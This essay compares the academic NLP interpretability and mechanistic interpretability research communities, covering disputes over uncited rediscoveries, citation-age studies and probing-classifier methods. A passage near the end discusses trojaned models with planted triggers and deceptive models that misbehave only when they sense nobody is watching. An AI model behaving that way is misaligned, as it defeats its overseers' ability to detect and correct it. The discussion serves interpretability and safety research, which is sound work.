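# How academic NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability researchers judge each other's work

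## The two research groups and what they study

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. Two groups of researchers have done much of this work on language models, the networks behind chatbots and machine translation. One group comes from academic natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. It publishes mainly at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The other group formed around Chris Olah, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and around people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. Its members call their work mechanistic interpretability (MI).

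Academic NLP researchers have said that MI researchers rediscovered methods and findings already published in NLP and failed to cite the earlier papers. MI researchers have said that academic interpretability lacked rigor. The two complaints are connected, since someone who thinks the older work is poor has little reason to read or cite it.

### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 for machine translation. A transformer language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary.

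*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation inside a transformer language model. The model uses an embedding matrix, $W_E$, to turn each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

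Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"). An MLP layer works on each token's vector separately and passes it through a large bank of units, the neurons. An attention layer moves information from one token to another. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ for the strength with which a head connects position $i$ to position $j$. The head then adds this to the vector at position $i$:

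$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Here $W_V$ determines what the head reads at the source token, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result at the destination. The head computes the strengths $A_{ij}$ from the vectors themselves, using two more matrices. All these matrices hold the model's weights, which are fixed by training and stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers and vectors the network computes as it processes an input, so they change with the text.

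A model with no layers has no attention, so it can only multiply the embedding by the unembedding, $W_U W_E$, and predict the next token from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A model with two attention layers can also use earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use a pair of heads to continue repetitions such as "ABABA", where the next token should be B. A head in the lower layer copies some information about the preceding token into each position, so each B position contains information about the A before it. At the final A, a head in the upper layer uses this information to attend to an earlier B and raises the logit for B. Elhage and colleagues named the upper head an induction head.

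Interpreting a model's insides means connecting its activations or weights with something that a person can state and test. Outputs alone do not show which algorithm a model uses, because many different algorithms can produce the same answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common motive for MI, but adds that a component's role only becomes visible through its effect on behavior. The account of induction heads is also a favorable case, because Elhage and colleagues left the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, out of most of their analysis after making little progress in understanding them.

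### Academic NLP interpretability, 2016 to 2020

NLP researchers were studying what language networks learn before transformers existed. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), a survey of the early work, describes precursors from before the revival of deep learning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of both groups, dates focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural models to as early as 2016. Most of these analyses examined recurrent networks, usually LSTMs. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and carry a vector forward from each word to the next.

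Older NLP systems relied on linguistic features, such as parts of speech, that their engineers supplied. Neural networks did without these, which raised the question of whether they had learned the same categories on their own. Belinkov and Glass describe much of the analysis work as an attempt to find out. Agreement between subject and verb was a recurring test case. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer "cabinet", so a network that reliably chooses the right verb form in such sentences has probably kept whether the subject is singular or plural somewhere in its activations.

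NLP interpretability research got its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in October 2018 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019), written by the workshop's organizers, reports 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Some contributors altered a model's input to see how its performance changed, and others designed networks that would be easier to explain or tested networks on simplified languages. Many trained a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Such a classifier is now usually called a probe, but in 2018 the technique had at least four names: auxiliary task, diagnostic classifier, probing and decoding.

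The best-paper award went to Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who used probes to find when and where an LSTM language model represented whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. They then used the probe's errors to nudge the model's activations toward the right answer, which improved its predictions. Academic NLP researchers were thus already changing a model's activations and measuring the effect on its output in 2018, a kind of experiment that later became common in MI. Two other submissions examined the attention heads of translation transformers, a year after the transformer architecture appeared.

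The main conference, ACL, then added a track called "Interpretation and Analysis of Models for NLP" in 2020. It was one of four new tracks among 25, which together received 3,429 submissions (ACL, 2020). Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the track as the sign that the field had become mainstream, after years in which many of its researchers had struggled to find an audience. By then the field's favorite model to study was BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, and people half-jokingly called the literature on it "Bertology".

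### MI from image networks to language models

The MI group began in computer vision. On 10 March 2020, the online machine learning journal *Distill* published *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first in a series of articles about circuits. All the authors worked at OpenAI. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons according to the series' Distill page, and planned to go through it neuron by neuron.

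Olah and colleagues made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features, meaning directions in the space of a layer's activations, are the basic units of a neural network. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that researchers can study rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different models, though they said they had only anecdotal evidence for this. Their best example was a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles, and they gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They inspected the weights that feed one such neuron from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer and found that the positive weights were laid out in the shape of a curve. They also used their understanding of the circuit to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result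 behaved much like the original.

The article takes its examples from vision and its ideal of good science from microscopy and neuroscience, and it does not draw on linguistics. The acknowledgements thank neuroscientists at length for pointing out weaknesses in method. The format was also unusual. *Distill* invited short articles interspersed with critical commentary, because a single circuit seemed too small a topic for an ordinary machine learning paper, and anyone interested could join the discussion on the journal's Slack.

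Several of these researchers then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and began studying language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify their December 2021 paper, which described induction heads, as the first to define mechanistic interpretability explicitly. It defined the term as an attempt to reverse engineer a transformer's detailed computations, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The researchers studied tiny models with at most two layers. They gave safety as their motive. Users and developers kept discovering unforeseen behaviors in large models, some of them harmful, and a readable account of the computation might reveal such problems earlier.

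With that paper, MI researchers were studying the same objects as academic NLP researchers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they followed the lead of earlier studies of attention heads but had a different goal, which was to give an end-to-end account of the computation rather than describe attention patterns. They referred readers to a review for the rest of Bertology. Saphra and Wiegreffe take a less generous view of the difference. They argue that MI was new and important within computer vision, but that its goals and methods within NLP "represented a direct continuation of the existing field".

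The two groups rarely met, partly because of where MI researchers published. Anthropic put its papers on its own website, where the researchers could keep adding to them. Olah later added a summary of follow-up work to the 2021 paper and corrected a diagram that a software bug had distorted. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, other MI work appeared until mid-2023 mostly on blogs, on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what their developers intend, argued against publishing at all because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Newcomers to MI often came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They may have thought NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested, when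 many didn't know the discussion existed.

Academics who searched a database would have found little work labelled as mechanistic interpretability (MI). In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science for work on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning, and found isolated items between 2010 and 2022 and 23 for 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" found 960 for 2024. These figures are a fair guide to what academics would have found by searching, but they undercount MI research because the database does not cover blogs and many relevant papers never use the term.

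### What "mechanistic" means

When Olah was looking for a name, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency methods. These methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and for an image classifier they produce a map highlighting the pixels that contributed most. Confidence in these maps was falling. In posts from 2024 that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, Olah recalls that shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague who was put off by saliency maps told him on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a word that would persuade such people to reconsider the subject, and he chose "mechanistic" to signal the different aim of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. The word appears in the author contributions note of *Zoom In*, which dates his first attempts to understand the "mechanistic implementations of neurons"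 to 2018.

So the term was a way of setting circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, and academic NLP was not its target. NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods now and then, but mainly they studied activations, attention and individual neurons, which is to say the insides of the model. Once the circuits researchers moved to language, their label no longer separated them from the people next door. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four senses in which people now use it:

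- **Narrow technical:** research that explains a network through causal mechanisms, at the level of its intermediate activations.
- **Broad technical:** any research that describes a model's internals.
- **Narrow cultural:** any research that comes from the MI community.
- **Broad cultural:** any interpretability research, above all on language models.

The narrow technical sense excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs and studies that find a correlation between an activation and some property without intervening. Some researchers use an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads fail this standard because one would still have to explain how the model recognizes "ABABA" as a repeating pattern.

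The technical and cultural senses of "mechanistic" do not always cover the same work. Giulianelli's 2018 study has a good claim to be mechanistic in either technical sense, because it described a model's internals and intervened on them, but it has nothing to do with the MI community. Reviews of the field also differ on what counts as mechanistic. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, classify probing separately, as a top-down search for concepts, and reserve "mechanistic" for work that builds up from components to causal accounts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that probing now often counts as mechanistic. Williams and colleagues deliberately use the term broadly enough to include earlier NLP and vision research.

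Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2021 Anthropic paper, published a popular guide to MI in 2022 that gave no strict technical definition of it. He wrote that MI "feels distinct", partly because of its culture and research taste. Activation patching is a technique that replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the guide classed this technique as MI but excluded ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, even though ROME uses activation patching and Nanda credited the technique to it. It is hard to see what technical criterion would include one and exclude the other.

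### Sorting papers by their authors

Saphra and Wiegreffe needed the narrow cultural sense because they were writing a history of two communities. In a footnote, they classify a paper as MI if its lead authors entered the field through the MI community or the alignment community around it, and as NLP interpretability if they have close ties to the ACL interpretability community, regardless of the paper's method. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher whose post they cite, had already wondered whether "mechanistic" marked anything more than "the authors' social network".

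Saphra and Wiegreffe apply the rule using their own knowledge of who belongs to which group, and they publish no list of names that others could check. They also belong to the NLP group themselves. Saphra had work at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and the two presented their history at the seventh, in Miami in November 2024. They did, however, discuss it with Olah and Nanda, whom they thank. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give much the same history, but they cite Saphra and Wiegreffe for it, so their account is hardly independent confirmation. They also say that both communities shared the goal of AI safety, which describes MI well but poorly describes NLP interpretability, whose main question was whether networks learn grammar.

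The rule is easy to apply to many papers. Giulianelli's paper, for example, counts as academic NLP and Elhage's as MI. The rule is harder to apply to people who work in both groups, some of whom are central to the dispute.

Atticus Geiger published a paper at BlackboxNLP in 2020, with Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts, that Saphra and Wiegreffe name as one of the first two to apply activation patching to neural networks. That would place him in academic NLP. In 2024, he and Nanda were among the organizers of the MI workshop at ICML, a general machine learning conference. They are also co-authors of a paper warning that one form of patching can create an illusion, and Geiger is a co-author of the reply disputing that warning. The rule can assign both papers because it is based only on the lead authors, so Geiger's co-authorship has no effect on the result.

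Sorting work by venue and research community can put similar methods in different groups, as Mor Geva's case shows. The "logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in 2020, applies the unembedding $W_U$ to the residual stream partway through the model to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Geva's 2022 EMNLP paper, which interprets the contributions of MLP layers in terms of the vocabulary, as an instance of the same method. By venue and community, her paper belongs to academic NLP, while the blog post belongs to the forums where MI developed. Geva also helped organize the ICML workshop.

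David Bau is harder to place than either, because the rule depends on how a researcher came into the field, and his collaborations don't show that. He wrote ROME with Kevin Meng, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP. He has also organized a regional MI workshop with Max Tegmark, who was among the organizers at ICML. On a course page, the Bau Lab assigns students both a review of transformer interpretability by Javier Ferrando and Anthropic's 2021 paper.

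Which group a researcher is placed in affects any comparison of the groups' work. Causal abstraction, for instance, is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one, and Geiger did much to apply it to neural networks. One could credit causal abstraction to academic NLP because he started there, or to MI because of the workshops he has since helped to run.

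## What counts as rediscovering a result

Most of the recorded complaints about MI researchers' citation habits are social media posts from 2023 and 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint with the writers' permission. The posts are short, some are jokes, and they accuse MI researchers of different things, from renaming old methods to not reading the literature.

### The complaints on record

In 2023 Jacob Andreas announced "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yoav Artzi wrote that a finding about language models reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg. He connected it with distributional semantics, which studies the meaning of words through the contexts they appear in. Artzi granted that current models probably do "much better", but he thought the ability was "likely not new". Shauli Ravfogel said other researchers had already published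 many of the claims in one post. He made an exception for its use of an autoencoder, though he suspected that many of the findings didn't depend on it. He also said the post left out much of the earlier work, and that this was "not atypical". In 2024 Tim Davidson described watching MI researchers "rediscover manifolds with non-trivial topologies in real time", which roughly means finding data arranged along loops and other curved shapes. He found this exciting and concerning, and recommended earlier work that would let them "skip some steps".

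Two of the posts are more about reading habits than about any single result. Yonatan Belinkov complained that a paper on interpreting and controlling models' representations ignored about five years of work on the subject. Michael Saxon wrote that many people who study large language models "don't meaningfully engage" with the ACL literature, but he also blamed ACL's preprint rules, which made it harder for young NLP researchers to post and publicize their papers early than for those who published at general machine learning conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that ACL has since dropped the policy. They also report that Neel Nanda conceded that MI researchers had begun submitting to general machine learning conferences but not to the NLP venues that specialize in interpretability.

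Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made the case at greater length in a 2023 essay addressed to his own community. He wrote that safety researchers who studied interpretability worked in a few places and had close personal ties. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start on projects and not spend much time reading, and had heard them call other people's work "traditional interpretability" in a somewhat pejorative tone. As evidence that their interests were narrow, he cited a survey of interpretability methods that he had co-written. Only four of its 21 subsections drew in significant part on work from the safety community, and only one was about circuits.

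This count shows that safety researchers worked on a small part of a large field, at least as Casper and his co-authors divided it, but not how much of their work repeated earlier results. A group can specialize in four areas and still know the literature on all four. Casper's complaint was also broader than that of the NLP researchers, because the neglected literature he had in mind came from many parts of computer science. He thought, for example, that earlier research on "entanglement" made the work on superposition less novel than it seemed, and that a method called contrast-consistent search was a form of probing.

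### Four kinds of overlap

Casper wrote that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" existing lines of research. These words describe different situations, and the posts by NLP researchers mix them too.

Two groups sometimes use the same procedure under different names. Academic NLP researchers had several early names for probing, and Andreas's joke suggests that MI researchers have added more.

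Researchers sometimes take an old idea into a new setting, such as by looking in a large transformer for something that others had found in word vectors or LSTMs. This may be a real contribution, since a finding about an LSTM needn't hold for a transformer. The new work may also go further than the old. NLP researchers had already described attention heads that behaved predictably, but Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the work on induction heads with explaining how pairs of heads interact.

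Independent discovery is common in science. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples", and the usual example is the invention of calculus by both Newton and Leibniz. Merton also counted cases in which a scientist discovers something without knowing that another scientist found it years earlier. MI researchers worked largely apart from NLP, so they were likely to make discoveries of this kind.

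Finally, researchers may know about earlier work and still not cite it. A reader of Casper's essay asked about causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation of a network by replacing the activations that should not matter if the explanation is right. The reader thought it was closely related to work on causal abstraction by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts. One of the method's developers replied that they had known this work well and thought theirs was "importantly different", but seemed to have forgotten to cite it. They hoped to correct this in a forthcoming paper.

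A single paper can belong to more than one of these kinds. Comparing two papers can show whether the later one repeats a procedure or moves an idea to a new setting, but not whether its authors knew of the earlier work, which is what separates independent discovery from omission. If an MI paper contains a renamed probe and doesn't cite the probing literature, its authors may never have heard of probes, or they may have known about them and not said so. Readers learned the reason for the missing citation in the causal scrubbing work only because someone asked.

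### Three tests

Three questions make a complaint about rediscovery easier to check:

1. Do the operations in the two papers match step by step?
2. Did the older paper already imply the new finding?
3. Does the newer paper cite the older one?

Answering the first question requires comparing which activations the researchers used, what they computed from them, what they changed and what they measured. The researchers' vocabulary isn't enough to establish or rule out a match.

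For the second, one can ask whether a careful reader of the older paper could have predicted the new result without running the new experiment. Hindsight makes this hard to judge. Merton used "adumbrationism" for the habit of reading a later discovery into older texts that only hint at it. Two readers of Casper's essay had this kind of dispute over finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for causality. One linked to a survey and said that many academics were already studying the question behind the framework, which is how to reason about causes when nobody has defined the variables in advance. The other answered that the survey discussed the problem without solving it. If that is right, the survey did not already contain Garrabrant's result, though it addressed the same question.

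The third question is the easiest to answer, with two complications. Authors may add a missing reference in a later version of an online article. Some ideas, such as the softmax function, are also so familiar that few people still cite their source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Familiarity is a poor excuse for the omissions in dispute, because the NLP researchers were complaining that MI researchers did not know the ideas.

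Credit can also move to whoever popularized an idea, and this has happened in NLP too. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, popularized ways of interpreting such vectors that researchers in distributional semantics had introduced earlier.

### From a missing citation to worse work

People often take a complaint about rediscovery as a judgment on the quality of the newer work. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

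1. The result already existed.
2. The MI researchers could have found it.
3. They didn't cite it.
4. The omission cost something.
5. So their work is worse.

The posts mostly assert that the result already existed. Artzi comes closest to showing it, because he names an example in a specific paper, but he says only that the ability is "likely" not new. To show that a result already existed, a critic would have to compare the operations and findings of the two papers.

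It is easier to show that MI researchers could have found the earlier work. NLP papers and surveys of them were available online, and Elhage and colleagues had referred readers to one of the surveys, so at least some MI researchers knew where to look. Newcomers had less help because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, popular MI guides often begin their reviews of work on language models in 2021 or 2022. This leaves out the years when NLP researchers did much of the earlier work.

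When a paper omits earlier work, the earlier researchers lose credit and readers get a wrong idea of what is new. Other researchers may spend time on questions that someone has already answered. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the field has repeated old debates as well as old methods, such as the debate over whether a correlation between an activation and a property is enough or whether researchers need to show a causal effect. The newer paper may also be weaker if it lacks a control or a stronger baseline (a simpler or older method to compare with) that others have already worked out. Belinkov's complaint included missing baselines of this kind.

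The conclusion that the work is "worse" can mean that it is less original or less reliable. A paper that presents an old result as new is less original than it appears, but its findings may still be correct. Researchers who unknowingly repeat an experiment have in effect replicated it, and getting the same result gives more reason to believe both papers. A missing citation therefore can't show on its own that a paper is unreliable. The critic also has to point to something in the older literature that would have changed the newer paper's conclusions, such as a control, a negative result or a better method.

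One reader made much the same demand of Casper, asking for a specific result that someone had claimed as new and that already existed elsewhere, or a real example of confusion. The reader called it a running joke in academia that someone always grumbles about a missing citation, and said that almost any paper looks less original in hindsight. The reader also thought it normal for groups in one community to use different terms for the same thing, but said that isolation that confuses people and wastes resources would be worse. Casper replied that he was objecting to more than missing citations. He thought the early circuits researchers had started a line of work that caused confusion and redundant effort, and said that the difference in terminology had confused and limited him personally. His experience is evidence that the difference caused problems, but it comes from one person and doesn't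 show that any of the circuits researchers' findings were wrong.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka summarize a different reply from the MI side, that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, but don't say who made it. If they did give deeper insight, that supports the value of the work but doesn't settle whether the researchers should have cited their predecessors.

### Circuits as programs, and deception as a trojan

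Casper made two comparisons that show how much these distinctions matter. In the first, he argued that MI requires "something much like program synthesis". Circuit researchers propose a hypothesis about what a network computes and then test it, and he thought finding the hypothesis was harder. A researcher who works from the network's inputs and outputs has to find a program that turns those inputs into those outputs. Program synthesis and program induction, established fields in which computers construct programs from specifications or examples, have the same aim. If the researcher works from the network's internal structure, the task is more like translating from one programming language to another.

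Casper pointed out that nobody had automated program synthesis for large problems, and that even translation between Python and Java was only partly automatic. He expected circuit analysis to stay difficult for the same reasons. So far it had explained simple processes that a person could program by hand. He wanted MI researchers to use existing methods that turn networks into decision trees or short programs, although he acknowledged that these methods had not scaled either.

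Program synthesis and circuit research are only loosely similar. A program synthesizer succeeds if its program meets the specification, whereas a circuit researcher has to find the algorithm that the network actually uses, not just one with the same outputs. Program translation is a better comparison because it also starts from existing code, but as Casper himself observed, programming languages are readable and a network's weights are not. A textbook on program synthesis also wouldn't have led anyone to predict induction heads. Circuit researchers can learn from the older field how hard the problem is, and they may find useful tools there. That is a good reason to read its work, but it doesn't mean they rediscovered its results.

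One reader thought the connection was possible but "far from obvious", and that calling it reinvention was much too strong. This reader also defended work on toy problems, saying it has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper found this plausible but vague. He thought toy work should eventually produce competitive engineering, and he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research. Another reader noted that Chris Olah and Nanda had already written about the similarity between MI and reverse engineering compiled software, and that Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper answered that they had drawn an analogy without taking any methods from it. The reader thought it was too early to judge, because Olah's and Nanda's posts were only about a year old.

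Another reader observed that almost any scientific model could count as a program, including the equations for how stars move across the sky. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because if it fits astronomy as well as it fits MI, it provides little evidence about whether circuit researchers have repeated anyone's work.

The second comparison was between deception and trojans. A trojan is a hidden behavior that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. A particular trigger in the input activates it. Casper argued that detecting and fixing deception in a model is an "almost identical technical problem" to detecting and fixing trojans. The difference, he said, is that a deceptive model would typically have developed the behavior during training without anyone planting it.

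One reader called this "a big stretch". Whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. Methods for detecting trojans would be enough if deception only meant that a model behaves very differently when it notices certain cues. Casper had left his main discussion of deception to a later essay in the series. The answer to the first of the three tests depends on the type of deception. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a sign that nobody is watching is very similar to a model with a trojan, and a detector built for one may well work on the other. A model that misleads people through ordinary-looking answers is not similar in this way. This is also a weak example of neglected literature, because Casper wrote that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work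 on trojans.

### The case for reframing old work

Some readers of Casper's essay disagreed that working on old ideas in new terms is a waste. One downvoted the essay mainly because it treated reframing as a fault. This reader argued that people don't see all the consequences of what they know, and that putting an old idea in a new way can lead them more quickly to the ones they missed. People who work out a result themselves may also learn a general method for finding such results, which they wouldn't learn by taking the answer from someone else. Another reader added that two groups with slightly different perspectives on one idea can help each other.

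Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but denied that it reliably is, and he didn't think it had been in the cases he described. He and his critics were partly arguing about different things. The defense of reframing is a good answer to the charge that MI researchers wasted their time, but a poor answer to the charge that they left out earlier work. People who reframe an idea can still cite its source, even afterwards, which lets readers compare the two versions without taking away the benefits of working it out independently. The groups also need to know about each other's work to help each other.

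### How far back NLP researchers cite

Citation habits across NLP give some idea of how unusual the omissions are. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of NLP research. About 62% of the cited papers had appeared within the previous five years. The share of references to papers at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to a historical low of about 17.5% in 2021. The average number of references per paper grew by about 42% over the same period, so lack of space doesn't explain the decline. Singh and colleagues attribute it largely to deep learning and the growing number of papers. They also mention anecdotes about new researchers who consider anything more than two or three years old an "old paper".

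"Forgotten Knowledge: Examining the Citational Amnesia in NLP" defines "citational amnesia" as the failure to cite enough good and relevant older work. According to the paper, nobody can measure this directly, because experts would have to judge which papers are good and relevant. The age of references is only a rough substitute, since an author may cite recent papers because they are the relevant ones.

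The trend also appears in other fields, but it is especially strong in NLP. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) compared NLP with 20 broad fields and found that NLP's references had the lowest average age, at 9.4 years, against 11.6 in linguistics and 14.9 in history. (Singh and colleagues give an average of only 6.0 years for NLP, but they used a different collection of papers.) An earlier study by Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger found no such bias in mathematics or physics, and linked the pattern to growth, since a fast-growing field has more recent papers to cite. Wahle and colleagues disagree, since they still found a decline after dividing citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers. This is a weak control, because the adjusted figure falls whenever the number of papers grows, even if citation age stays the same.

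Two later studies examine research that is more like MI. Much MI research comes from companies, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the references in industry-funded AI papers became steadily more recent between 2018 and 2022. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compares research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, with the older study of metrics for evaluating generated text. In 2025, the average paper cited was 3.6 years old in reward-model research and 5.0 years old in metrics research. The paper takes this as a sign both that reward-model researchers overlook earlier insights and that their field is changing quickly.

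A preference for recent work explains only some of the omissions that NLP researchers complained about. Levy and Goldberg's paper was nine years old when Artzi brought it up, and NLP researchers also cite papers of that age much less. But Belinkov was complaining about the omission of work from the previous five years, the period from which NLP researchers take most of their references. The separation between the groups is a more likely explanation, and Wahle and colleagues name unfamiliarity with research from other fields as one reason why relevant work goes uncited. NLP researchers may likewise be missing recent work in linguistics, since their references to that field are 13 years old on average, while the computer science papers they cite are mostly four to ten years old.

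## The case of probing classifiers

When Andreas joked in 2023 about reinventing probing, academic NLP researchers had been using probes for about seven years. They had also published a good deal of criticism of the method, and an MI researcher unfamiliar with this criticism could easily leave out an important control. Probing is therefore a good case for applying the three tests for rediscovery.

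### How a probe works

A researcher who wants to know whether a language model represents parts of speech might start with sentences in which people have labeled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. She runs the sentences through the model and saves the activation vector at each word, usually from one layer. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the label from the vector, without changing the model's weights, and tests it on held-out sentences. If it does well, the activations contain information about parts of speech that a classifier can extract.

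The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

$$\hat{y}_i = \text{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation vector at word $i$, and training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. $A$ has one row per label. Multiplying a row by $h_i$ gives that label's score, so each label has its own direction in activation space, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Some researchers prefer a probe with one or two hidden layers, because a model might store a property in a way that no linear probe can read. But such a probe is also better at working out the answer by itself.

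### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe may score high on part-of-speech tagging because the model has organized its activations by part of speech, or because the probe has learned the task from the labelled examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task, as long as the activations preserve all the information in the input.

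They devised control tasks to measure how much a probe does by itself. The real task has 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can only succeed by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

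$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tried this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 built out of LSTMs. The results, in percent, include these:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
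| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so much of its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags may come from memorizing which tag each word usually has. Even the linear probe could memorize a good deal. Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe at the time, did not reliably reduce memorization, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten units did.

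Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe scored higher on the first layer simply because that layer made the word easier to identify.

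Other academic researchers soon questioned the remedy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule scores worse on this measure, even if it is equally accurate, and researchers don't need to tune it against a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had found it the most selective. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Hewitt and Liang's random labels depend on the word's identity, which activations usually do contain, so a high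 control score reflects the activations as well as the probe.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of MI for AI safety, teaches them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used them to check whether its probes scored well just by detecting how far along a model was in its written reasoning. The researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the real probes they checked this way did better than their controls.

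### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing a property from BERT's activations and measuring whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and then projected every activation onto the probe's nullspace, which holds the directions that don't affect the probe's scores. If $W$ is the probe's matrix and $P$ the projection, then $W P h = 0$ for every activation $h$, so the probe can no longer distinguish the labels. Because a new probe might still find the property along other directions, they repeated these steps until a new linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label.

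Any damage to the activations might make BERT's predictions worse, whatever information it removes, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives percentages except in the second column.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
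|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels (a word's grammatical role) | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much BERT's performance depended on it. Six properties is a small sample for a correlation, but the phrase-start result is enough to show that a model may not use information that a probe can decode.

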